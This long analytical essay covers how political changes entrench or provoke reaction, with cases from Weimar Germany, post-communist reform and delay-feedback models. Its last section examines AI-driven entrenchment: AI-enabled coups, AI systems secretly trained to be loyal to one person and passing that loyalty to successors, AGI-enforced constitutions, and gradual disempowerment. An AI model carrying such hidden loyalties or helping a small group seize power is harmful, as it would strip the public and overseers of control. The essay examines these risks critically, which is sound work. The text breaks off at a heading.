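In both Central America and European farm policy, some arrangements lasted for long periods. In *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* (2015), the political scientist Michael Bernhard uses the term *chronic instability* for cases in which a country has one critical juncture after another and none of them produces a lasting order. His example is Germany between the end of the First World War and the founding of two German states in 1949.

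In November 1918, with the war lost, sailors and workers rebelled and the emperor gave up his throne. Two months later, three parties that supported democracy won 76% of the vote, and they soon wrote a new constitution. To get through those months, the republic's leaders and the unions had made bargains with people who had little enthusiasm for democracy. Army commanders promised to support the government, and in return it left the officer corps largely in place. Employers feared the government would nationalize their firms, so they recognized the unions and accepted an eight-hour day.

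These bargains soon weakened. In June 1920 the three parties won only about 44% of the vote and never had a majority again. Once the danger of revolution had passed, employers began demanding longer hours, and at the end of 1923 a government decree allowed many of them to go beyond the eight-hour day.

The republic survived attempted coups and hyperinflation, and in the later 1920s it seemed fairly stable. Then the Depression hit, and from 1930 no chancellor had a dependable majority in parliament, so chancellors governed through the president's emergency powers. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932. President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933, and by mid-July the Nazi Party was the only legal party. Hitler's regime ended in 1945 with Germany in ruins and occupied by four foreign armies.

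Bernhard proposes three causes of chronic instability. The first is *external shocks*, which can hit an institution before it has had time to gain supporters. The Depression reached Germany when the constitution was ten years old. The defeat of 1945 is a less clear example because Germany had started the war.

Another cause is that the conditions that open a juncture can also block a settlement. Military defeat brought down the German monarchy and gave democrats their chance, but the same defeat forced them to sign a peace treaty that took territory from Germany and required it to pay reparations. Many Germans blamed the republic for both, and nationalists claimed that democratic politicians had betrayed an undefeated army.

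His remaining cause is *changing actors*. A bargain lasts more easily when the people who made it are still around and about as strong as they were. The Nazis were a minor party in 1928 and the largest in parliament by 1932. They had made no promises to the republic and had no reason to protect it.

Bernhard links this pattern to Mahoney's reactive sequences, because the responses to one settlement helped to destroy it and shape the next. The republic's history fits this well in some ways. Officers, monarchists and employers who had lost influence in 1918 spent years trying to regain it, and several helped put Hitler in power. The direction of change also reversed, as Germany went from monarchy to democracy and then to dictatorship.

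But the Depression wasn't a response to anything the republic had done, and without it the Nazis might have stayed a minor party. This outside event mattered at least as much as any event in the sequence. The term "reactive sequence" describes how Germans responded to the crisis, but it doesn't explain why the crisis came when it did.

Two attacks on German democracy show that it became easier to overthrow, whereas entrenchment would have made it harder. In March 1920, right-wing officers seized Berlin, and a general strike defeated them within days. In July 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen deposed the elected government of Prussia, the state where most Germans lived. More than five million people were out of work, and union leaders decided against a strike.

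For a while after January 1933, Germany looks self-reinforcing. The Nazis took every important step, all in the same direction, and each step left their opponents with fewer ways to resist. Soon no group inside the country could remove Hitler. But his conquests provoked a reaction abroad, bringing together a coalition that could. An observer who looked only at German politics in 1938 would therefore have badly overestimated how long his government would last.

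Removing Hitler's appointment would also change the outcome more than removing any other middle event. The historian Henry Turner argued that the likeliest alternative in January 1933 was a military government. That would have been bad for German democracy, but it might have avoided a world war. Without the war, Germany would not have been occupied or divided. By contrast, many of the smaller crises of the 1920s could probably have gone differently without much effect on the outcome by 1949.

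The West German constitution of 1949 was itself a reaction to this history. In July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists together had won a majority of seats, so they could bring down any government, but they would never have formed one together. The new constitution therefore allowed parliament to remove a chancellor only by electing a successor at the same time. It also made the president much weaker. This reaction lasted, and the constitution, with some changes, now applies to the whole of Germany.

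Bernhard's three causes may explain why. The new state faced no shock like the Depression in its early years, and its economy grew quickly. The occupation that had created the opening also protected the settlement, because Western troops stayed and their governments wanted the new state to succeed. The political actors had also changed in its favour, since the Allies had banned the Nazi party and dissolved the army, and the Soviets had seized the great estates in the east, whose owners had been among the Weimar Republic's most powerful enemies.

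East Germany lasted 41 years, almost three times as long as the Weimar Republic. It depended heavily on Soviet support and collapsed soon after the Soviet Union made clear that it would not use troops to save it.

### When does a reaction lead to something durable?

In these histories, a settlement was most likely to fail when its opponents kept both a grievance and the power to act on it. The Weimar Republic left many of its enemies in the army, the courts and the boardrooms, and had little to offer to win them over. This may have been unavoidable, since the government needed the army in 1918 and had only a few months to design a new state.

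The settlements that lasted dealt with opponents in very different ways. European farm reformers paid their opponents. Costa Rica abolished its army to make it harder for the next faction that lost an election to fight, but it also let losers compete again. Calderón, who went into exile after the civil war, ran for president in 1962. In West Germany, the Allies broke up the organizations that had fought democracy, but many former Nazis found they could have comfortable careers under the new system. In Guatemala and El Salvador, the armies used terror against their opponents.

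All of these methods worked for at least three decades, but some worked better than others. By Mahoney's dates, military rule lasted 31 years in El Salvador and 32 in Guatemala, and both countries had long civil wars. Costa Rica's democracy has lasted more than 75 years. This compares only a few countries, but it makes sense that a settlement would last longer if its opponents can accept it. Repression stops them from reversing it for a time, but usually gives them more reason to try.

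Outside powers could help a political change last or help end it. The United States interrupted Nicaragua's reforms in 1909 and then helped to set up a National Guard, whose commander, Anastasio Somoza, used it to found a family dictatorship that lasted over 40 years. In West Germany, American support helped a democracy to survive. In farm policy, international trade rules partly served the purpose that foreign troops served elsewhere, because they made it harder for a later government to return to the old policy. The outcome seems to depend on whether the outside pressure lasts long enough for people at home to adjust to it.

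A new arrangement was also more likely to last when people were reacting against the old one. European farm policy had critics throughout, but most of them wanted reform to go further. In Germany after 1930, the loudest critics wanted to abolish the republic. A forecaster who only counted protests would have been right to worry about Weimar, but wrong to expect angry farmers and trade disputes to bring back the farm policy of the 1980s.

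We can't use these three histories to estimate how often reactions end in a settlement, because scholars tend to study the most dramatic changes. Mahoney and Bernhard also used these countries to develop their ideas, so the countries can't independently test those ideas. To estimate frequencies, a researcher would have to choose a large sample of reforms without knowing how they turned out and ask the same four questions about each one. Two researchers should probably do this separately and compare their answers.

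## How speed affects which kind of sequence follows

On 23 September 2022, Liz Truss's British government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Investors sold British government bonds, and the pound fell to a record low against the dollar. Within 24 days a new finance minister had cancelled almost all of the cuts, and Truss resigned the same week. The Nazis also moved fast in 1933, banning every other party in less than six months.

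Both changes were fast, so speed alone doesn't determine which kind of sequence follows. The result depends more on whether a change strengthens the people who gain from it faster than the people who lose can organize. Bond investors could act within minutes, but German democrats would have needed much longer than they had.

### Growth against reaction time

An example with invented numbers shows how much this comparison can matter. Suppose a change gives its beneficiaries a growing advantage, such as more money or members, and their opponents need 24 months to organize. By the time the opponents act, an advantage that doubles every 24 months will have grown to 2 times its original size, and one that doubles every 4 months to 64 times.

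In general, the advantage grows by a factor of 2^(T/D), where T is the time the opponents need and D is the doubling time.

| Time opponents need | Doubles every 24 months | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Organizing sooner helps much more when growth is fast. Opponents who cut their preparation time from 24 months to 12 reduce the advantage they face from 64 to 8 in the fastest case, but only from 2 to 1.4 in the slowest.

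If the opponents start with ten times the beneficiaries' resources, after 24 months they are still well ahead if growth is slow, but far behind if it is fast. The two sides are level at 24 months if the advantage doubles about every seven months, so a modest change in speed around that rate could decide who wins.

Real advantages don't keep doubling, because a party eventually runs out of people to recruit and a firm runs out of customers. Opponents may grow too, sometimes by using the same new methods. A party with 64 times the money also won't get 64 times the votes. The time opponents need to respond isn't fixed either, because a sudden change may alarm people who would have ignored a gradual one.

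### Why a late reaction differs from a prompt one

Opponents who act late may still be strong enough to win, but they are more likely to overshoot the previous status quo and cause a new problem in the opposite direction.

Budd (2021) explains this in *The shower equation* with a familiar example. Someone finds the shower too cold and turns up the heat. The hot water takes time to travel through the pipes, so they feel no change and turn it up further. The water then arrives far too hot, and they turn it down too far. If the pipes were shorter, the same person would have no trouble.

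Political opponents can make the same mistake when they respond to old information. They may campaign against last year's tax bills and elect a legislature that keeps cutting taxes after the bills have fallen.

The simplest model of this is a single equation:

x'(t) = −k x(t − τ)

Here x is the distance from the old state, k is the strength of the reaction, and τ is its delay. The left side is how fast x is changing now. The right side is the push back toward the old state, which depends on what x was a time τ earlier.

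In *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, Haskovec (2020) describes three outcomes, which depend on k multiplied by τ. If kτ is no more than about 0.37, the system returns smoothly. Between about 0.37 and 1.57, it overshoots and swings back and forth, but the swings shrink. Above that, each swing is wider than the last.

Suppose a reform raised a tax by 100 points and the reaction started a year later. The equation gives these results, with time counted from the start of the reaction.

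| Strength of reaction (k, per year) | kτ | What happens to the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | Falls steadily, and is 18 points above its old level after five years |
| 1 | 1 | Falls to 50 points below its old level, rises to 24 above it, then gradually settles |
| 2 | 2 | Falls to 150 points below its old level, rises to 208 above it, and keeps swinging wider |

If the opponents in the last row could react within a month, kτ would be only 0.17, and the tax would return smoothly to its old level. They would be just as angry and strong, but responding to recent events.

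*On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (Wang, 2014) derives the exact thresholds for kτ, which are 1/e and π/2. For a solution of the form e^(λt), the equation becomes λ = −k e^(−λτ). Writing z for λτ gives z e^z = −kτ. For real z, the left side is never lower than −1/e, so a smooth return is possible only if kτ is at most 1/e.

At the upper threshold, the swings neither grow nor shrink. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) uses the same equation and shows that a full cycle then lasts four times as long as the delay. If opponents took two years to react, policy would take eight years to go from one extreme to the other and back.

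Wang also shows that, for a given delay, the quickest smooth return happens at exactly 1/e, and pushing harder causes an overshoot. Opponents who can't act quickly would therefore return to the old state most smoothly by acting gently. But people who have waited years to win are unlikely to hold back.

The speed of the original change doesn't appear in this equation. A bigger reform makes all the swings bigger, but doesn't affect whether they shrink or grow. Speed could still matter indirectly if a sudden loss makes people react more strongly, or if events move too fast for statistics and courts to keep up.

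Speed matters directly if the change keeps growing while opponents prepare. We can represent this by adding a growth term:

x'(t) = g x(t) − k x(t − τ)

In 1950 the mathematician N. D. Hayes worked out the conditions under which a system like this settles down. No reaction, however strong, can settle it unless gτ is below 1, so the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. Opponents who need 24 months to react can therefore contain something that doubles every 24 months, but only if the strength of their reaction, k, puts kτ between about 0.69 and 1.16. A weaker reaction can't keep up with the growth, and a stronger one produces widening swings. If the change doubles every 4 months, they have to react within about 6 months.

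### What the delay model leaves out

These equations are rough guides, and nobody has measured k for a political movement. Real swings can't widen forever, because a legislature can't cut a tax below zero and campaigners run out of money and patience.

People can also learn to wait, as most of us do with an unfamiliar shower. Legislators may cancel a tax cut once they see the problem has gone. The model also assumes that everyone reacting wants to return to the same earlier state, which wasn't true of California's tax revolt.

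The basic model also gives every opponent the same delay. Haskovec examines delays that vary, including a case where some people react almost immediately and fewer and fewer react at longer delays. Haskovec notes that a smooth return then requires k times the average delay to be at most 0.25, a stricter limit than in the basic model. But a short calculation shows that the swings always shrink, however strong the reaction is. This suggests that a country where courts, newspapers and local elections respond at different times may be steadier than one where everybody waits for the same national election.

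### A test after communism

The collapse of communism in Europe and the Soviet Union allowed researchers to study who resists rapid change. From 1989, more than two dozen countries began replacing planned economies with markets, some much faster than others.

In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski predicted that reform would close inefficient factories and raise prices before it brought any benefits. Voters would turn against the reformers during this "valley of transition," and reform would then proceed in spurts, "advancing, stumbling, retreating and advancing again."

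Economists call this pattern of early losses and later gains a *J-curve*. Under this pattern, the losers can organize more easily, because a steelworker who has lost his job knows exactly what he has lost, while the benefits of stable prices are spread over everyone. Some scholars concluded that governments should shield reformers from voters until the benefits arrived. Przeworski disagreed because he thought this would damage the new democracies.

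In *Winners Take All*, Hellman (1998) tested the forecast. He set aside six countries affected by war and sorted the other 19 into four groups, using World Bank scores for how far each had freed its prices, foreign trade and private businesses. The advanced reformers were Poland, Hungary, Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The countries that had reformed least were Ukraine, Belarus, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan.

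In six of the 11 countries that had reformed most, voters punished a reform government by replacing it with more moderate parties. But the new governments mostly kept the reforms, and some went further. Hungary and Lithuania adopted tough programmes to stabilize their economies after socialist parties won.

Hellman reports only two cases between 1989 and 1994 in which a country's scores fell, in Bulgaria and Slovakia, both from 0.9 to 0.8. But his table also shows Poland's rating for private business falling from 0.9 to 0.7 in 1993, the year the country's former communists won an election. Some of these numbers may be misprints, since the table includes scores of 1.3 on a scale that should end at 1. Even if the Polish figure is right, the rating had partly recovered a year later.

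### The winners who stopped halfway

The costs of reform didn't follow the forecast either. If faster reform meant a deeper valley, the advanced reformers should have suffered most.

| Group | Output in 1994, as % of 1989 | Rise in inequality since the late 1980s | Unevenness of reform | Average months a leader stayed in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83 | 18% | 0.27 | 25 |
| High intermediate | 65 | 43% | 0.74 | 26 |
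| Low intermediate | 57 | 53% | 0.59 | 62 |
| Slow | 72 | 30% | 0.17 | 44 |

Inequality here means the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it. Unevenness is the variance of a country's scores on nine kinds of reform, such as privatization, banking and competition law. A high variance means that the country had gone far on some reforms and hardly begun others.

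The countries that stopped partway did worst, and Hellman explains this by looking at who gained. When a government freed foreign trade but kept domestic energy prices low, managers of state firms could buy oil cheaply at home and sell it abroad at the world price. They also took subsidized loans meant for production and lent the money at high interest. In Russia, the richest fifth increased its share of national income by 20 percentage points.

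These early winners opposed further reform because it would end their profits, but they didn't want communism back either. Bankers opposed measures to bring down inflation, and new factory owners blocked rules that would have protected other shareholders. Hellman calls the result a *partial reform equilibrium*.

Thorough reformers created some of the same opportunities, because a government can free prices overnight but needs years to build courts and working banks. But they closed the gap sooner. The danger in rapid change may therefore come less from its overall speed than from some parts moving much faster than others.

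This case also complicates the distinction between the two kinds of sequence. The half-reformed economy reinforced itself because it gave its beneficiaries money to defend it, but the wider move toward markets did not, because the first steps gave some people a reason to block the next ones. When the winners from a change are growing richer, a forecaster should expect them to defend what they have but shouldn't assume they want more change.

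Hellman also found that ordinary people who lost from reform helped it continue by limiting the winners' power. Countries with stronger political rights had reformed further (a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match), as had countries governed by broader coalitions (0.72). Frequent changes of government may also have limited the winners' power. Where a leader lasted only two years, the early winners had less time to turn their money into a secure hold on policy.

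### How far the test goes

Hellman grouped countries by how much they reformed, not how fast. Hungary's first elected government, for example, chose to reform slowly, and the country still counts as an advanced reformer. His results are therefore good evidence against stopping halfway, but much weaker evidence for moving quickly.

The correlations may also have other causes. Countries near Western Europe tended to be richer and hoped to join the European Union, which could explain both their democracy and their reforms. Hellman says his figures on changes of government can't establish cause and effect.

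Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, took account of several of these differences in a study of 25 countries up to 1999, judging progress by inflation and output per person. For an otherwise typical country at peace, his model predicts inflation of around 55% in the most democratic system and more than 110% in the least democratic. Output would be about 24% below its 1987 level in the most democratic system and 32% below it in the least democratic.

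Slantchev found that higher unemployment was associated with better economic results in democracies. His model predicts that a democracy's output is 28% below its 1987 level with unemployment at 4%, but only 20% below it with unemployment at 20%. If losers had been the main threat to reform, high unemployment should have been associated with worse results, especially in democracies.

That finding is less decisive than it looks. A government that closes failing factories and brings down inflation will usually cause unemployment, so high unemployment may show that reform was going ahead. Inflation and output also depend on many things besides reform. And Slantchev couldn't measure the influence of the winners, which is central to Hellman's explanation.

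Leaders who stayed in office longer tended to have lower inflation and better growth, which partly supports Przeworski's model. But the effect was weak in democracies, where fear of voters should have made it strongest.

Timothy Frye's *Perils of Polarization* offers a rival explanation for the countries that got stuck. It attributes their incoherent policy to a long struggle between two strong camps, former communists and anticommunists, in which each tried to impose its own programme and neither succeeded. On this account, businessmen who had captured the state needn't have been the main cause. Both explanations could be true, and Frye's looks more like a reactive sequence.

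In *The Politics of Economic Liberalization*, Geddes reviewed research on reform outside the region and also concluded that the groups that lost from it, especially organized urban workers, had less influence than observers had expected.

But Hellman's scores end in 1994, which is too early to detect a slow reaction. In 2010, for example, Hungary began taking over the private pension savings that its workers had built up since 1998. This was a large reversal of a market reform 12 years after it began, although the main motive was probably to reduce public debt. Przeworski seems to have been right that voters would punish reformers, but he was mostly wrong that this would bring back the old policies, at least in the early years.

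### Rules that never settle

In some countries, neither the winners nor the losers of a change secure a lasting result. In *Lessons from Latin America* (2013), Steven Levitsky and María Victoria Murillo describe *serial displacement*, in which a country often completely replaces its constitution, electoral rules and other institutions. They contrast this with rich democracies, where institutions usually change gradually.

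They blame extreme uncertainty and a frequent mismatch between those who write the rules and those who hold real power. Haste probably makes both worse. Designers with only a few months can't easily find out who will be strong enough to wreck their plans, and they have little time to bargain with those people.

A constitution written quickly can still last, as Ecuador shows. An assembly wrote its 1998 constitution in about six months, and it lasted ten years. Another assembly wrote the 2008 constitution in about eight months, and it was still in force in late 2025, when voters rejected a plan to begin replacing it. The drafting times were similar, but in 2008 the people who wrote the rules also held the power, in Levitsky and Murillo's terms, because the president, Rafael Correa, supported the new constitution and stayed in office for almost nine more years.

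Frequent replacement of rules can become self-reinforcing. If people expect a rule to disappear within a few years, they won't train for it, build a business around it or spend much effort defending it, which makes it easier to replace. This is Arthur's mechanism of adaptive expectations, except that here it sustains instability.

A rule can also survive because nobody enforces it. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo argue in *The Politics of Institutional Weakness in Latin America* that formal rules still have only a weak effect on behaviour in much of the region, after more than three decades of democracy. Employers have no reason to fight a labour law they can ignore, so its long survival would be weak evidence that it is entrenched.

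### What decides the direction

A fast change is more likely to provoke an effective reaction if the losers keep some power they can use quickly. Investors can sell within minutes, soldiers can act within hours, and judges can sometimes act within days. When Donald Trump barred travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries in January 2017, a judge blocked part of the order the next day. Trump then narrowed it twice, and the Supreme Court upheld the third version in 2018. Voters may have the greatest power in the end, but they usually have to wait for an election.

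The reaction also starts sooner if people can see what they have lost, and speed usually makes losses more visible. A tax that doubles in one year causes more alarm than one that rises by 7% a year for ten years, although the result is almost the same. But losses from even a very fast change can be hard to see if they are spread thinly or difficult to trace. Few Russians could have worked out how much poorer they were because a manager had exported cheap oil.

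Finally, it matters whether people receive the gains before the reaction begins. Two of Truss's main tax cuts survived. The cut in the tax on buying a home had taken effect the day she announced it, and Parliament was already passing the reversal of a rise in payroll tax. Most of the cuts her successors cancelled had not yet saved anyone any money.

Hellman's evidence suggests that it also matters how widely the gains are shared. Combining this with the losers' power gives a rough forecast.

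| | Many people gain before the reaction | Gains come late or go to a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Losers keep power they can use** | Opponents win elections and concessions, but the change mostly survives (Estonia's market reforms) | Reversal, perhaps with an overshoot (the 1988 Medicare expansion) |
| **Losers have little power they can use** | The change reinforces itself | A few winners hold the change where it suits them (Russia in the 1990s) |

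Greater speed can move a change from one box to another. It can bring gains sooner, which helps the change last, but it can also alert the losers while they are still strong. Speed does most to prevent a reaction when it takes away the losers' votes, money or access to courts before they can use them. The losers' remaining power is therefore probably the best thing to check first, because it is visible within weeks, while it may take years to learn who has gained.

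## Ways fast AI-driven change could entrench itself

The losers of a political change usually keep some power because the government still needs them. It needs soldiers to obey, taxpayers to pay and officials to turn up for work, so each group can cause trouble by refusing. Several writers argue that AI could entrench a political change by doing these people's jobs.

A political change is *AI-driven* when AI capability causes or enables a shift in who holds power or in the rules. For example, a president's victory over striking police is AI-driven if he can ignore the strike because machines patrol the streets. A decree he would have issued anyway isn't AI-driven just because he asked a chatbot to draft it.

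Most of the arguments are about AI systems well beyond today's, often called *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which could do almost all the mental work that people do. Nobody can test these arguments directly yet, but we can check whether each step follows from the one before and whether the early steps have begun.

### Soldiers who never refuse

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops into the parliament building. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out, but that he had held back. The legislators voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring it.

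Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many other people to go along with it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a handful of people might be able to seize power on their own. A head of state could openly insist that military systems follow his personal orders. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a system to be loyal to himself, and that system might pass the hidden loyalty on to successors it helped build. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for hacking, weapons design and strategy.

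*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains that governments now depend heavily on the people who guard them. A ruler who badly mistreats his security forces, or the population they come from, risks a coup. Even totalitarian states need people to staff the secret police, and individual officers can refuse an order. AI could weaken both checks, and better surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it starts.

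The argument is least convincing about the transition to these machines, when people still make up most of a government's forces. The generals and legislators who would have to approve the change are among those who would lose from it, so they have good reason to insist that the machines obey the law instead of one person. Someone could install a secret loyalty without approval, but they would have to hide it from colleagues, testers and the customer.

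But a coup might not require replacing a whole army. Yoon sent only a few hundred soldiers into the parliament building. A president with a few hundred reliable machines and an army that stayed in its barracks might have succeeded, so this kind of coup could become possible long before the army is fully automated.

### A lead that buys a bigger lead

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects AI to speed up AI research. Each improvement would then make the next one come sooner, and even a small lead could soon become decisive.

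This depends on progress accelerating, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two countries improve their AI in the same way, but one is three months behind. If capability doubles every 12 months, the follower always has about 84% of the leader's capability. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. After 21 months the follower has half the leader's capability, and less than three months after that it has about a ninth.

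In the second case, capability would become infinite after 24 months, so something would have to slow the leader down before then, perhaps a shortage of chips or electricity. If the slowdown came early enough, the follower could catch up, but if it came late, the leader might already have used its advantage to stop the follower from competing. MacAskill thinks a country or alliance with such a lead would probably take steps to keep it.

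There is some evidence that AI has begun to help with AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the figures rest on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Overall progress looks steadier. The research group Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That steady rise doesn't fit an accelerating lead, though an index of test scores might miss the early stages of one.

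Leads in AI also shrink as knowledge spreads to competitors. Companies hire each other's staff and study each other's products, and some publish their models for anyone to download. A country that wanted to keep its lead would have to prevent much of this, which might also slow its own researchers.

### Rules with a permanent guardian

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he conceded that his case was "pretty hand-wavy" and lacked an in-depth technical report. The physicist Jess Riedel, whose informal notes Karnofsky had used, later made the case more fully with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022).

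In their unusual sense of "lock-in", a feature of the world is locked in once people have much less reason to be uncertain about how it will turn out in the long run. This includes policies that rulers could easily reverse but never will. It also includes events whose effects last even though political arrangements keep changing. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligent AI. The winner's system of government might change many times, but who won could still matter centuries later.

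The most durable arrangement they consider is an institution run by AGI. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how a dominant country might use one to keep a constitution in force forever. The country would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and build its police and military systems to follow the AGI's rulings. It would store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As newer systems learned and changed, officials or machines could reload the original to check whether the newer ones had drifted from it.

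Mahoney described four ways an institution can end, and MacAskill suggests how technology could block all of them:

- *Competition* might stop if one power controlled the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another.
- *Outside shocks* would do less damage if AI could predict them, and there would be fewer new inventions to upset the existing order.
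- *An elite might never weaken* if its members stopped ageing or made digital copies of themselves.
- *Beliefs might never change* if rulers could design the minds of the next generation. A government that had done this wouldn't even need to watch its citizens.

This argument is more persuasive about how someone could keep control than about how they would get it. A country can't build every important police and military system to its own design until it has already beaten or absorbed its rivals. Two countries could instead agree to a treaty enforced by AGI, but each would need to verify what the other's machines would do.

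The checking procedure would also preserve mistakes. If the designers trained the original system badly, it would enforce the wrong constitution, and every later system would have to match the original. Even the right constitution might fail in circumstances its designers had not foreseen. The American constitution has lasted since 1789 partly because people have amended it 27 times and reinterpreted it far more often. MacAskill allows for rules that include a procedure for changing them, but a more flexible constitution is less certain to preserve what its designers wanted.

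A much weaker form of entrenchment may already be happening. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early decisions about training and governance that leave traces in later AI systems. For example, some Chinese models refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects, apparently because of national rules. But developers can retrain a model, so these imprints are fairly easy to remove if the people in charge want to.

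### From ten years to ten million

A ruler might be able to turn temporary control into permanent control. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the leaders have a 90% chance of getting through each stage, and each stage lasts twice as long as the last, starting at 10 years. They would have about a 59% chance of lasting five stages, or 310 years, and a 12% chance of lasting 20 stages, or more than 10 million years. These figures depend most on the chance staying at 90% as the stages get longer, which means that the risk of losing power in any one year has to halve with each stage.

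Few rulers have managed anything similar. To show how often people in power try to entrench themselves, MacAskill cites Mary I of England, who burned Protestants; Elizabeth I, who outlawed Catholic Mass a few years later; Hitler; and Pol Pot. These examples support his point about attempts, but Elizabeth reversed Mary's policy, Hitler's government lasted 12 years, and Pol Pot's lasted less than four.

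MacAskill can reply that such rulers died or lost wars, and that future technology might prevent both. The leaders would still need to get each new technology before the previous stage ran out, and before anyone who wanted to overthrow them got it.

### A state that needs its citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the claim that governments have treated their citizens fairly well partly because they needed them. States had a reason to build schools and extend political rights when they wanted soldiers and skilled workers, and they needed people to pay taxes without constant coercion. The argument doesn't depend on anyone staging a coup or wanting one.

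Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will push companies to replace workers with AI wherever it is cheaper or better. Tax revenue would then come mainly from AI profits, so governments would lose less by ignoring ordinary citizens. They compare this with *rentier states*, which get much of their money from sources like oil exports and so depend less on taxing their people. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, while the rest of the population has little influence.

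If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it and firms will spend less on teaching those who do, which makes the takeover more likely. Arthur calls this mechanism adaptive expectations. AI companies could also spend some of their growing profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, and use that influence to grow further.

Governments could protect people's incomes by taxing AI profits and sharing the money, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this could make the political problem worse. Citizens would depend for their living on a state that no longer relied on their taxes.

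The argument relies heavily on AI replacing most human work. Workers still receive around 60% of American national income, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. Norway also gives reason to doubt that a government with another source of money will necessarily neglect its people. It became rich from oil after 1969 and stayed a democracy, probably in part because it already was one. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their government has never been as independent of them as the theory assumes.

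Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* considers only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaves out organized opposition. He also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls China's economy more tightly, so the outcomes may be quite different in each.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may become poorer and weaker than countries that don't. Differences between countries would then persist only if the more cautious ones could still defend themselves and support themselves economically. They also suggest that AI-equipped security forces could make effective protest much harder. Their scenario therefore becomes irreversible mainly if AI also replaces soldiers and police.

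### Outpacing opponents or disabling them

The four mechanisms would affect opponents differently.

| Mechanism | What makes it self-reinforcing | Effect on opponents |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces soldiers and officials | Authority, because control of force brings more control | Disables them |
| A lead in AI grows | Learning and set-up costs | Outpaces them |
| AI enforces fixed rules | Authority, and a design that resists change | Disables them |
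| States need their citizens less | Authority and adaptive expectations | Outpaces them first, and may later disable them |

If a change only outpaces its opponents, they can recover when the side that is ahead makes a mistake or growth slows. They also benefit from organizing sooner or using the same AI. None of this helps much once the change has taken away their power to resist. For example, a union that can call a strike in a day instead of a month gains nothing if the employer no longer needs its members.

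A mechanism that outpaces opponents could still be dangerous if it let someone disable them. For example, a country with a temporary lead in AI might use it to break into its rivals' computers and shut down their research. Without a step like that, a lead in AI looks more like a lead in any other industry, which can last for decades but often doesn't.

### Commercial growth and political power

So far, AI has grown mostly as a business. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualized revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that the figure was near $70 billion.

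Spending on this scale creates large set-up costs for new competitors, but it might not protect the present leaders for long. British investors lost a great deal of money after the railway boom of the 1840s, but trains still run on many of the lines they paid for. AI chips, by contrast, wear out or become obsolete within several years, so today's companies have to keep spending to maintain their position.

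Money isn't the same as political power, either. Even $70 billion is only a little over 1% of what the American federal government collects in a year, and no company can levy taxes or imprison its critics. To show that AI companies are becoming politically entrenched, we would need evidence that governments are finding it harder to act against them.

Companies can try to buy influence directly. In August 2025, investors and executives from the industry launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state regulation of AI. The group's launch shows what its backers want, but they may not get it.

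They may also gain allies among the people who depend on them. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of employees, service firms and infrastructure providers whose livelihoods depend on the industry's growth. American health insurance became hard to replace in a similar way. But if Hellman's findings about the winners from market reform apply here, these people would defend their incomes without necessarily supporting further change. For example, an electrician who builds data centres has a good reason to oppose a ban on them, but that doesn't give the electrician a reason to want AI in charge of the police.

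Governments can become dependent as customers too. The US Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies reported 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department can make these four suppliers compete with each other, and American law lets a president order companies to put defence contracts first.

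Smaller countries have fewer options. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and Ukraine had no real alternative. Many governments could end up in the same position with AI, since a few American and Chinese companies make most of the leading systems. Those governments would entrench a foreign supplier, and perhaps also the government that can give that supplier orders.

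### How fast AI is improving

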